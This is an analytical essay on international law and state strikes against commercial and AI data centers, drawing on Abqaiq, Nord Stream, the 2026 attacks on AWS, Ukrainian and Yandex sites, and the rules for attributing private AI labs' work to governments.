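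On the day Pompeo spoke, however, al-Maliki said the attack "was not against the Kingdom" but against the international community, according to the Saudi financial news site Argaam. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman similarly told CBS that Iran had struck the heart of the global energy industry, not only the Saudi one. In CBS News' *Mohammad bin Salman denies ordering Khashoggi murder*, he agreed that the attack was an act of war but hoped the response would not be military.

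Washington thus emphasized the harm to Saudi Arabia, while Riyadh emphasized the harm to other countries. Both had a practical reason, because a government that says it has been attacked comes under pressure to retaliate. The wording also matters legally, because other states may use force in collective self-defense only if the victim says it has suffered an armed attack and asks them for help, as the International Court of Justice held in 1986. It would be even harder to say which state was the victim if a foreign company owned the site.

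The E3 leaders took a middle position. They wrote that the attacks may have been against Saudi Arabia but "concern all countries". They proposed diplomacy with Iran, including on its missiles and the war in Yemen, and repeated their commitment to the 2015 nuclear agreement. The formal dispute that the three governments began with Iran in January 2020 was over its breaches of that agreement, not the attacks.

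#### Sanctions and troops

When asked, Trump said a lethal strike on Iran would be proportionate, but he did not order one. On 20 September the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank and its sovereign wealth fund, the National Development Fund. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said this would cut off Tehran's last source of funds, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iran's Central Bank*. The central bank was already under American sanctions, so the practical effect was probably small.

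The Pentagon also sent air defenses to Saudi Arabia, and by mid-October it had sent or kept on about 3,000 additional troops. Saudi Arabia joined an American-led naval coalition in the Gulf. US officials later told reporters that the United States had also carried out a secret cyber operation against Iran. The Security Council passed no resolution on the attack.

Several things could explain this restraint. Iran denied responsibility, nobody had died, the oil was flowing again and Trump did not want a war. It is unclear from the evidence which mattered most. If the plant had stayed shut for months and petrol prices had doubled, Trump would surely have faced much more pressure to bomb Iran.

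The Council did condemn Iran in March 2026 for attacking neighboring states. In that case, Iran had openly fired missiles and drones at several countries and had disrupted shipping for much longer. A state that bombed a data center with its own aircraft could not easily deny it, so the 2026 case may be the better guide in that respect.

Data center customers would also have less protection than oil importers had in 2019. Rich countries held about 61 days' supply of oil when Abqaiq was hit, according to Capuano. Customers can't stockpile computing power. They could move their work to other data centers, but only if those had room, and the most advanced AI chips are often in short supply. An outage might hurt foreign customers more quickly than the loss of Abqaiq did, although one site would provide a smaller share of the world's computing power than Abqaiq did of its oil.

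#### Aramco's owner

An obvious objection to using Abqaiq as a precedent for private data centers is that the Saudi government owned all of Aramco on the day of the attack. Seven weeks later, the company said in Saudi Aramco's *Announcement of Intention to Float on Tadawul* (2019) that the government would sell some of its shares on the Saudi stock exchange. The sale, in December, covered only 1.5 percent of the company.

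The objection is right about owners. No foreign shareholder lost money at Abqaiq, and Saudi Arabia was both the host state and the owner's home state, so it could absorb the damage and decide how strongly to protest. If a Chinese missile hit an American company's data center in a third country, the company would ask Washington for help, and its lenders and insurers would make their own demands. Abqaiq is not evidence of how Washington would respond.

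The Abqaiq attack is better evidence about how a site's customers affect the reaction. Pompeo based his claim on the plant's location, and the E3 leaders spoke of the danger to all countries. Neither he nor they mentioned who owned the plant. Aramco also behaved like a commercial supplier, selling one in every eight barrels of crude produced in the world, mostly under long-term contracts with outside buyers. A private plant in the same place that processed as much oil would probably have prompted similar statements.

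El-Shifa was privately owned, and its owner, Salah Idris, got very little redress. But he was one businessman with few powerful friends, and his dispute was with the government that had bombed his factory. Amazon or Microsoft would have far more influence on its home government, and would normally be asking that government to act against someone else.

### Nord Stream, 2022

The Nord Stream pipelines, which ran under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany, did have foreign owners and lenders. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, held 51 percent of the company that owned Nord Stream 1, and two German firms, one Dutch firm and one French firm held the rest. Gazprom owned all of Nord Stream 2, but five European energy companies had lent money for it.

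On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured three of Nord Stream's four lines near the Danish island of Bornholm, outside any country's territorial waters. Few customers lost gas, because Russia had stopped deliveries through Nord Stream 1 weeks earlier and Germany had suspended approval of Nord Stream 2 shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February. The investors lost an asset whose future was already doubtful.

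The European Union and NATO called the Nord Stream explosions deliberate and promised a united response to attacks on European infrastructure, but named no culprit. Each side in the Ukraine war blamed the other or the other's allies. In March 2023 Russia asked the Security Council to set up an international investigation. Only Russia, China and Brazil voted for the proposal. The other twelve members abstained, several saying that the national investigations should finish first.

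Denmark, Sweden and Germany each investigated the Nord Stream explosions. Sweden closed its case in February 2024 because it found that it lacked jurisdiction. Denmark closed its case the same month, after concluding that the explosions were sabotage but that there were insufficient grounds for a criminal case in Denmark. German prosecutors continued and identified Ukrainian suspects.

This was awkward for Berlin, which was one of Ukraine's largest suppliers of arms. Germany pursued individual suspects but did not cut that aid or impose any penalty on Ukraine. Italian police arrested Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian army officer, in August 2025, and Italy handed him over in November. A Polish judge refused to extradite another suspect, reasoning that if Ukraine had blown up the pipelines, it had done so in a just war of defense. Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, said the problem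 with Nord Stream 2 was that it had been built.

Poland had opposed the pipelines for years because they let Russia sell gas to Germany without sending it through Poland or Ukraine. Its reaction suggests that a government's view of an attack can depend heavily on whether it wanted the target to exist. Similarly, a government that feared a foreign company's AI might publicly condemn a strike on the company's data center but be privately relieved. Other governments could still be furious, especially those whose firms had paid for the building.

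Kuznietsov went on trial in Hamburg on 14 October 2026, the first person tried over the explosions. He is alleged to have led a team of divers, an explosives expert and a boat captain (*Ukraine ex-military officer stands trial over Nord Stream sabotage*, 2026). The charges include causing an explosion and being an accomplice to war crimes by attacking civilian infrastructure. His lawyers argued that Ukrainian secrecy law prevented him from speaking in his own defense, but on 27 October the court refused to end the trial, ruling that another country's conditions of service do not limit a defendant's freedom to testify in Germany (ABC News, *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial*, 2026). Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, denies that his country was involved.

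Four years after the Nord Stream explosions, no court has settled whether a state ordered them. Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026) suggested that the trial could test Berlin's support for Kyiv. That may happen if the judges find that Ukraine's government gave the order, but so far Germany has prosecuted the explosions as a crime rather than responding to them as an attack. Secrecy made this easier, because a government that does not know who is responsible has a reason to wait, and by the time it finds out, it may have good reasons to avoid a confrontation.

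The defense has also argued that Russia used the pipelines as a "weapon" to pressure Europe politically and economically (*Trial defence says Russia used Nord Stream pipelines as 'weapon'* (2026)), and that destroying them may not have been a crime. Prosecutors call the pipelines civilian infrastructure. Lawyers would have much the same argument about a data center that served both hospitals and an army.

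## Attacks on commercial data centers in the wars of 2026

Lawyers have had real attacks on data centers to debate since March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centers in September, and in October Ukraine struck sites belonging to Russia's biggest internet company and biggest bank. All three attackers were already at war, and none said it was trying to stop a rival from developing AI.

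*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the Gulf strikes as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers. Data centers had been hit before. Russian missiles struck one that belonged to Ukraine's government early in the 2022 invasion, and Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders' Data Center and Airbase* includes a photograph, dated February 2026, of one damaged by Ukrainian drones in Russian-occupied Prymorsk.

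### The Gulf and Tehran

On 1 March, the day after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran began, Iranian Shahed-136 drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes fires, power cuts and further damage during the firefighting. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, but reports suggested that the drone had landed nearby, so it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the data center.

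People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Amazon urged customers to copy their data to other regions, and eleven days later its UAE sites were still not working normally.

Iran also lost a data center when a missile hit one in Tehran belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah. The US Treasury sanctioned the bank in 2007 for helping to finance Iran's missile program, and the bank later absorbed several others that the armed forces had owned. An attacker could point to these military connections, although handling soldiers' pay does not obviously contribute to the fighting.

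Later Iranian attacks hit Amazon's operations in Bahrain again. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers located far enough from other groups that one zone can back up another. On 15 September AWS said it had permanently lost the customer data in one of its three UAE zones and in every zone in Bahrain, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*. Six months after the first strikes, AWS was still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones.

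The losses fell mainly on customers who had kept the only copy of their data there. Most customers had restarted their work in other regions, AWS said in a notice quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Backups in the same country protect well against a power failure or a flood, but they were little use in a war that reached every Amazon site in Bahrain.

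### Ukraine and Russia

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers and telecoms sites in mid-September. According to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure*, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, thought the Kremlin was trying to weaken Ukraine's economy because Russia was doing badly on the battlefield.

On 25 September a strike damaged a data center in a Kyiv office building that belonged to the telecoms company Datagroup. The company kept its services running from backup sites. The attack on the city that day killed at least three people, and TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* reported disrupted internet in 100,000 households. The next day a strike shut down a Cosmonova data center, interrupting several television channels. By 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data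 centers of at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox'* (2026).

Some of these companies had foreign owners. Since 2024, Datagroup has belonged to a group controlled by the French investor Xavier Niel. Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, lost a data center on 27 September. Its main shareholder, VEON, is based in Dubai, and Kyivstar's shares trade in New York. Neither France nor the UAE seems to have treated the strikes as attacks on its own companies, though France was already arming Ukraine and had little need for a separate complaint.

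Ukraine struck back at five Russian sites in eleven days.

| Date | Place | Company | What is known of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Fire and a complete shutdown; two of Yandex's three supercomputers were there |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules knocked out |
| 11 October | Vladimir region | Yandex | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | Undisclosed; by one account the site was still under construction |
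| 18 October | St. Petersburg | VKontakte | Undisclosed |

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, as well as taxi, delivery, payment and email services, and rents cloud computing to other companies. It regularly practiced for the loss of one of its six major data centers, but Ukraine hit three of them in four days.

Banks, retailers and news sites also lost service because they kept their data on Yandex's machines, and people with diabetes had trouble with apps that track their blood sugar, according to Meduza (2026). Some customers could not access money in their Yandex accounts. Commercial courts reportedly postponed hearings, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026).

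Yandex advised its cloud customers to arrange backup capacity with competitors, including VK Cloud. About a week later, Ukraine hit the St. Petersburg data center that served VKontakte, a social network owned by VK Cloud's parent company. Most experts expected repairs to take months, and some expected them to take years. Russian rules made the problem worse by requiring companies to store data inside the country, whereas Ukraine had moved critical data to servers in allied European states. *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, reported that Russian firms had since begun looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

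People outside Russia also lost service. On 11 October, Yandex users in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food, and Meduza reported similar problems in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* described widespread disruption to daily life in the countries where Yandex operates.

#### The damage to Russian AI

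The October strikes are the closest thing so far to an attack on a country's AI industry. Ukraine hit the data centers that housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers, which the company used to train its AI models. The supercomputers ran on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will struggle to replace because of Western export controls. Sberbank's site was also meant for AI. The broadcaster CNA headlined its report *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026).

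Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, said the strikes put Russia far behind in the AI race. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also expected them to set Russia back, but to have almost no effect on the global race, because Russia was already three to five years behind the United States and China, according to one Russian university's estimate. *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (The Moscow Times, November 2026) likewise described the damage as an added burden on an industry already short of chips and electricity.

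Rival governments therefore had no reason to think the strikes had changed the balance of AI power. An attack that destroyed a leading American or Chinese training site would alarm them much more.

### What the attackers said

Schmitt (2026) emphasizes in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that a wartime attacker must meet both parts of the military-objective test: the site must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. When in doubt, the attacker must presume that the site is civilian.

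#### Iran

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security, an American website on law and national security, found this reason unacceptable on its face, because an attacker must determine what a building is used for before bombing it.

A better argument for Iran is that the American military might have been using the sites. Amazon shares a large Pentagon cloud contract with Microsoft, Google and Oracle. But a contract with the owner is not enough to make a data center a lawful target. The particular building must serve the armed forces or be certain to do so later, and there was no public evidence that the Gulf sites did.

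American rules also made it unlikely that the Gulf sites held secret military files. The Pentagon requires its cloud contractors to store government data in the United States or on military premises unless an official authorizes otherwise. According to Just Security, if American forces used the Gulf sites, they were more likely to be running AI programs there than storing secret files, because a nearby computer responds faster than one across an ocean. The article concluded that the strikes were unlawful if the sites neither had a military use nor were almost certain to have one later, but that too few facts were public for a final judgment.

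Part of its analysis would make it hard to justify bombing a training site, even in wartime. A data center is a legitimate target only if the military is using it or plans to use it. It does not become one because a model the military uses was trained there. An attacker who struck before training finished would have to show that the armed forces were going to use the site itself, not merely that they might want the resulting model.

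#### Russia

Russia's Defense Ministry justified the attacks by saying that the targets served Ukraine's military. On 26 September it said the Ukrainian data centers "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". After the attacks on Kyivstar and Omega Telecom, it said the companies provided the army with mobile service and fast internet, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. On 11 October it again linked its targets to Ukraine's military, according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026).

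The ministry also posted a picture of a drone with the words "Digital detox" and "Mandatory!", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). The joke is about depriving the public of the internet, which makes the military explanation harder to believe.

Ukrainian soldiers surely use Kyivstar, as millions of civilians do. That may satisfy the first half of the test, which Just Security considers a low bar. Russia would still have to explain what definite advantage it gained from each strike. If providing ordinary phone service to soldiers were enough, almost any telecoms company in a country at war would be a lawful target.

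#### Ukraine

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy described the Yandex strikes as retaliation. He told journalists on 8 October that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers and "We hit back," adding that he could not give all the details.

Retaliation does not satisfy either half of the test. Ukraine's drone forces had given a military reason for the Prymorsk strike, saying that attacks on such infrastructure disrupted Russian command and logistics. The strikes on Yandex may have had a similar effect, but Zelenskyy did not say so. He suggested afterwards that they had reduced the number of Russian bots, the automated accounts that spread propaganda. Cybersecurity experts reported that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49 percent of its usual level, though others soon disputed the connection to the strikes. Even if the strikes did reduce hostile posts, that would probably not count as a military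 advantage.

Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) shows how casually the news of the Kaluga strike came out. Fire Point, which made the drones, announced it on Telegram and boasted that the data center was Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. The Ukrainian General Staff's announcement that day, as Xinhua reported it, was about missile and rocket fuel facilities.

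Soon after the October strikes, Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examined the justifications both countries had offered. The pro-Kremlin outlet ANNA News then presented the two professors as critics of Ukraine, on the grounds that Kyiv had not shown the Russian sites had any military use. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argued in *Data Centers at War* that a country's peacetime choices about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face later.

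Legal commentators also disagree about whether an attacker must assess a data center as a whole or in parts. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that a data center is not a single object, so a lawyer should assess the building, the servers and the data separately. According to Just Security, once the armed forces use part of the building, the whole building and the servers inside become military objectives. A government defending a strike on a data center that the armed forces shared with hospitals would prefer the second reading.

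### How other governments reacted

The fullest international response to any of these attacks was UN Security Council Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran in March for attacking its neighbors. China and Russia abstained. Bahrain drafted the resolution on behalf of the Gulf monarchies and Jordan. Amazon sites in two of the sponsoring countries, Bahrain and the UAE, were still disrupted at the time.

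According to the summary in Security Council Report's *S/RES/2817* (2026), the Council found that Iran's strikes broke international law and seriously threatened peace, and demanded that Iran stop. It deplored attacks on "civilian objects" and the resulting casualties. The summary does not mention data centers, though it mentions Iran's threats to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The host states evidently cared most that Iran had fired on their territory, and they had much other damage to complain about. Citing the resolution as a condemnation of attacks on data centers therefore relies heavily on the phrase "civilian objects".

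The United States was already bombing Iran, so nobody can separate its response to the attacks on the data centers from the rest of its war. As Amazon's home country, it might otherwise have been expected to protest most strongly.

The US government's reaction to Ukraine's campaign is a little more informative. President Trump complained about Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries, which he blamed for higher oil prices, but he does not seem to have made a similar complaint about Yandex. This may be because refinery attacks can raise fuel prices for Americans, few of whom would notice a Yandex outage.

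China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the Kaluga strike without comment and added that Russia had also been targeting Ukrainian data centers. No government seems to have punished Iran, Russia or Ukraine specifically for these attacks, although the European Union already had broad sanctions on Russia, so a separate penalty would have been hard to spot.

A Western government might have taken Yandex's side a few years earlier. A Dutch company listed in New York owned the business until 2024, when it sold the Russian part to Russian investors. The Russian state owns most of Sberbank.

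Among the countries where Yandex has customers, Kazakhstan's response is the best documented. Yandex's services were back by the next day, but in the meantime rival taxi company inDrive had a rush of passengers and too few drivers. In The Astana Times' *Yandex Services Resume in Kazakhstan* (2026), the ministry responsible for digital policy says that the servers in Kazakhstan holding Kazakh users' personal data were working normally, but that storing data at home and keeping a platform running "are separate tasks". The ministry was helping Yandex restore its services, treating the strike as a technical problem with a supplier.

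Kazakhstan had good reasons to be quiet. It depends on trade with Russia, it has avoided taking sides in the war, and the outage was short. A country that permanently lost its hospitals' records, as some of Amazon's customers lost their data, would presumably say more.

The attacks have had more effect on plans for new data centers. The UAE is reportedly reviewing its plans for the giant Stargate campus, which Iran has threatened, and war damage insurance in the Gulf has become more expensive. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables that connect them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

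### Why a peacetime strike could go differently

When a state bombs a country it is not fighting, other governments first ask whether it has started a war. That question did not arise in Ukraine, where the full-scale war was in its fifth year. It did in the Gulf, but Iran had launched hundreds of drones and missiles at its neighbors, and the Council dealt with all of these attacks together. After a preventive strike on one data center, other governments would have only that strike to judge.

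Deaths elsewhere also drew attention away from the data centers. Around the time of Ukraine's first strike on Yandex, which hurt nobody, a Russian missile killed 29 people in Pryluky, and another attack killed 33 people aboard two buses in Kramatorsk. Foreign ministers had more reason to discuss those deaths than disruptions to taxi apps. After an attack in peacetime, the lost services might well lead the news.

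Governments had also chosen sides long before Ukraine's strikes, and those that wanted Ukraine to win had little reason to criticize it for answering Russian strikes in kind. A state that struck first in peacetime could not claim to be retaliating. The mild reaction to Ukraine's strikes is therefore weak evidence of how governments would react to an American strike on China or a Chinese strike on the United States.

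Some of the evidence should hold up better. Even large, well-run companies could not restore service quickly, and Amazon could not recover some data at all. Russia could easily cite a military use, because armies do rely on commercial networks and outsiders could not check its claim. Foreign customers lost service within hours of the attack on Yandex's third site.

Ukraine took only about three weeks to retaliate for Russia's campaign with a larger attack on the same kind of target. Fortune noted that a drone carrying a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data center. O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects states to attack data centers even in conflicts short of war as they learn how much depends on these facilities. The United States, which has far more of the world's large data centers than any other country, would have the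 most to lose if such attacks became normal.

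## When a private AI developer's work counts as its government's

After the March attacks on Amazon's data centers, Iranian news agencies published a list of dozens of sites in the region that Iran could attack as "enemy technology infrastructure," including data centers of other large American technology companies (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, *In the Line of Fire*, 2026). The Intercept (2026) noted these companies' close work with the Pentagon and suggested that their server farms might now be targets on a par with arms factories.

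Iran was already at war, so the legal dispute was about whether enemy forces were using the buildings. Schmitt explains that potential military use is not enough. For example, a warehouse does not become a target because it holds electronic parts that an army might someday buy. A state at peace cannot rely on this wartime test, because the rules on targeting do not permit anyone to start a war. It would have to claim self-defense against a country whose government may neither own nor run the AI project.

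Its argument would have three steps:

1. The company's work is legally the work of its government.
2. That work is an armed attack, or an imminent one.
3. Force against the company's data center is therefore self-defense.

Israel and the United States could skip the claim about companies when they bombed nuclear facilities, because governments owned them.

### The rules of attribution

Attribution is the set of legal rules that determine when the conduct of a person or company counts as that of a state. These rules are usually taken from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. A state is generally not responsible for what private people and companies do, but four of the exceptions could matter for an AI developer.

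Article 4 covers state organs, meaning every part of a government from the cabinet to a town council, whether or not its work is commercial. An AI laboratory inside a defense ministry would be an organ, and the government could not avoid responsibility merely by denying it that status in domestic law.

Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they exercise it. The commission gave the example of a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when its officers police the trains but not when it sells tickets. Under the same rule, an AI company that decided visa applications under a statute would act for the state in making those decisions, but not in training its next model.

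Article 8 covers people or companies that act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it has to concern the particular conduct in dispute.

Under Article 11, private conduct counts as a state's own if the state acknowledges and adopts it. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue until the United States met Iran's demands. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that this turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. Praise alone is not enough, so a president who congratulated a company on its new model would not make the company's work the government's.

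#### How much control is enough

Most disputes over private groups are about the meaning of "control" in Article 8. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had paid, armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua asked the Court to hold the United States responsible for their abuses. The Court refused because even general control over a group that depended heavily on American support was not enough. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the specific operations in which the abuses took place.

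In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of war crimes. The judges had to decide whether Yugoslavia's role had made the war in Bosnia international, and they held that "overall control" of an armed group was enough. The state had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, not just finance and equip it, but it did not have to direct each operation.

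The ICJ returned to the question when Bosnia sued Serbia over the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. The Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) reports its finding that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide there, but were neither organs of the Yugoslav state nor acting under its effective control. The Court rejected the overall control test for this purpose because that test would make states responsible for too much.

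Antonio Cassese, who had been one of the judges in the Tadić appeal, criticized that choice in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007). Awn Al-Khasawneh, vice-president of the International Court of Justice, dissented from its 2007 judgment, arguing that overall control was the better test when a state and a group share a criminal aim.

The Tadić test would do little to help a striking state, though the state would naturally prefer it. The tribunal applied overall control to groups with a military structure. For individuals and for groups without one, it still required specific instructions or the state's public approval afterwards. An AI company is well organized but is not a militia. Al-Khasawneh's argument about a shared criminal aim does not fit either, because a government and a company that both want better AI share a lawful aim.

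### Five kinds of AI developer

#### No government contract

None of the four articles applies to a company that sells its AI to businesses and the public and has never worked for the state. Its government taxes it, regulates it and perhaps tests its models, but this does not amount to directing it.

An American strike on a Chinese developer could run into this problem. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, found no evidence that Chinese AI labs had been deeply involved with China's military industry. American officials often respond to such points by citing China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. But a general duty to help when asked is not an instruction, so the United States would have to show that Chinese officials had made a request concerning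 the AI project it bombed.

Chinese officials influence companies through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, government purchasing, the allocation of compute and informal guidance, a method the Cairo Review calls "state steering". The International Law Commission treated this kind of guidance as an act of the state, but the company's response is a separate act. Article 8 would cover the company's training runs only if the pressure came close to an order. That is hard to judge from outside, particularly in a country where companies rarely refuse.

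The US government has gained similar influence. Under an executive order of June 2026, AI developers can volunteer to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. The order rejects a licensing system. But that same month the government shocked Europe by temporarily placing export controls on the AI company Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The government said it had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5, which Anthropic had to withdraw for a time. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions.

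The episode shows that Washington can block a model, but not that it ordered anyone to build one, as Article 8 would require. If Washington were running the company, it probably would not have needed to use export controls against it.

#### Defense contracts

Leading American developers have much closer ties to the armed forces. Amazon shares a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with three competitors. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Fried notes that in the same month Anthropic became the first leading AI company allowed to run its models on classified government networks. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA) to help with cyber operations against China.

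As with the railway, each piece of work has to be assessed separately. If the NSA tells Anthropic's engineers which Chinese networks to probe and they do it, China can fairly attribute that work to the United States under Article 8. But the company may also be training a general model for millions of customers, which the NSA's instructions do not cover. Buying a product does not give the buyer control of the seller's research either. To justify a strike in self-defense, China would also have to show that the probing was an armed attack, and governments have not treated spying as one.

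Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 also counts against attributing the company's work to the US government. Anthropic had agreed to national security work but refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. A striking state could hardly describe Anthropic as a tool of the US military while the two were publicly disputing what the military could do with the company's models.

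#### Government shares

State ownership of a company is usually not enough to make the company's conduct the government's. The International Law Commission noted that international law normally treats a company as separate from its owners, even when the owner is a state. A tribunal that settled claims between Iran and the United States did not attribute a seizure of property by Iran's state-owned oil company to Iran, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to order the seizure. In other cases the tribunal did hold Iran responsible, because the government had used its position in a company to get a particular result.

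The same reasoning would apply to AI. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a large AI developer, and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. President Trump has shown interest in government stakes in leading AI labs, and his administration already holds shares in the chipmaker Intel. A board seat gives a government an easy way to give a company instructions. Minutes of a meeting where the state's director gave instructions would be good evidence of them, but the shareholding alone would not.

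#### A crash program

A private developer's work is easiest to attribute to its government if the government decides to build superintelligence and hires the company to do it. The nearest model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US Army hired the chemical company DuPont to build and run the project's plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of one dollar. The government owned the site and used the plutonium in its own weapon. Under today's rules, DuPont's work there would certainly count as the work of the United States.

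The Cairo Review expects American control to grow in stages, with a crash program near the last. The government would classify some of the development work, direct how companies use their capacity, give them priority for chips and power, and provide secure sites, but the companies would stay privately owned. If officials also chose the goal of a training run, Article 8 would cover the run. The government would probably still be responsible for the project if the project's staff ignored some orders, because disobedience does not end effective control over an operation.

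No such program is publicly known in either country. If a secret one existed, the striking state would have to rely on intelligence that it might not want to publish, as the United States did after El-Shifa.

#### A lab its government cannot restrain

A company might also defy its government, operate from a state too weak to police it, or lose control of its own AI system. Some people would consider these cases the most dangerous, but they are the hardest to attribute to the government, because a government that cannot control a lab in practice does not control it in the legal sense.

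A striking state might then drop the claim that the lab's work is the government's and argue instead that the government is "unwilling or unable" to stop the lab. Terranova (2023) examines the contested doctrine that a state may use force on those grounds against an armed group in another country. The doctrine developed in response to groups that had carried out attacks, whereas the lab has only carried out research.

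#### What rival governments believe

Officials may find all this more convincing than a court would. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts regard the engineers at the NSA as proof that American AI companies serve the state, while American analysts often assume that Chinese labs are effectively nationalized. On the public evidence, China could make the stronger claim, because it could name contracts, agencies and staff, whereas an American president would have to rely mainly on what Chinese law allows officials to demand.

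Governments sometimes assign blame without meeting the legal standard, as France, Germany and Britain did after the Abqaiq attack. But that attack had burned a large plant, and the only question was who had done it. After a preventive strike, the striking state would be asking other governments to blame the country it had just bombed for work that had not yet hurt anyone.

### Why attribution is not enough

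Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state commits a wrongful act only if conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation. Attributing a company's lawful work to its government therefore does not make that work wrongful. Even in the crash program, the striking state would have proved only that another state was building AI.

The ICJ's Nicaragua judgment makes it hard to argue that training a model is an armed attack. The court held that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself, apart from limits the state has accepted. It also held that supplying weapons to rebels in another country may be unlawful but is not an armed attack. Training a model seems further from an armed attack than arming people who are already fighting.

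Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, reached the same conclusion about China in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*. They were looking for lawful ways to slow China's AI program, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles. They thought it "extremely unlikely" that developing AI would amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States, which ruled out self-defense. They argued that some cyber sabotage, such as corrupting Chinese models' training data, might still be lawful because it would not amount to force, but bombing a data center plainly would be a use of force.

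Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state's bid for sole access to superintelligence is already coercive and "can be considered an act of war", because such access could let it overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. On this view, a rival that sabotages the bid is defending itself, and critics who call the threat of sabotage aggressive have mistaken the victim for the attacker.

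The disagreement is about whether gaining the power to defeat everyone is itself an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a victim might have no chance to respond once a rival had that power. But the UN Charter permits self-defense against an armed attack, not against an "act of war", and a state does not attack its neighbors by becoming stronger than they are. Israel made a similar argument for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the Security Council unanimously rejected it.

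They also predict that norms will change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. That could happen, since custom changes when states act in a new way and others accept it as lawful. But a state that relied on this prediction to justify a strike would be asking for approval under a rule that did not yet exist, and the countries with the most advanced AI would have strong reason to resist that rule.

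Imminence is a separate problem that arises only if an attack is expected. If a government used a finished model to shut down another country's power grid, and the damage was severe enough to count as an armed attack, the rules for attributing a company's conduct to a state would not be needed, because the soldiers or intelligence officers who carried it out would be state organs. The developer's legal status would matter mainly before then, when its research is the only conduct that could be attributed to the government.

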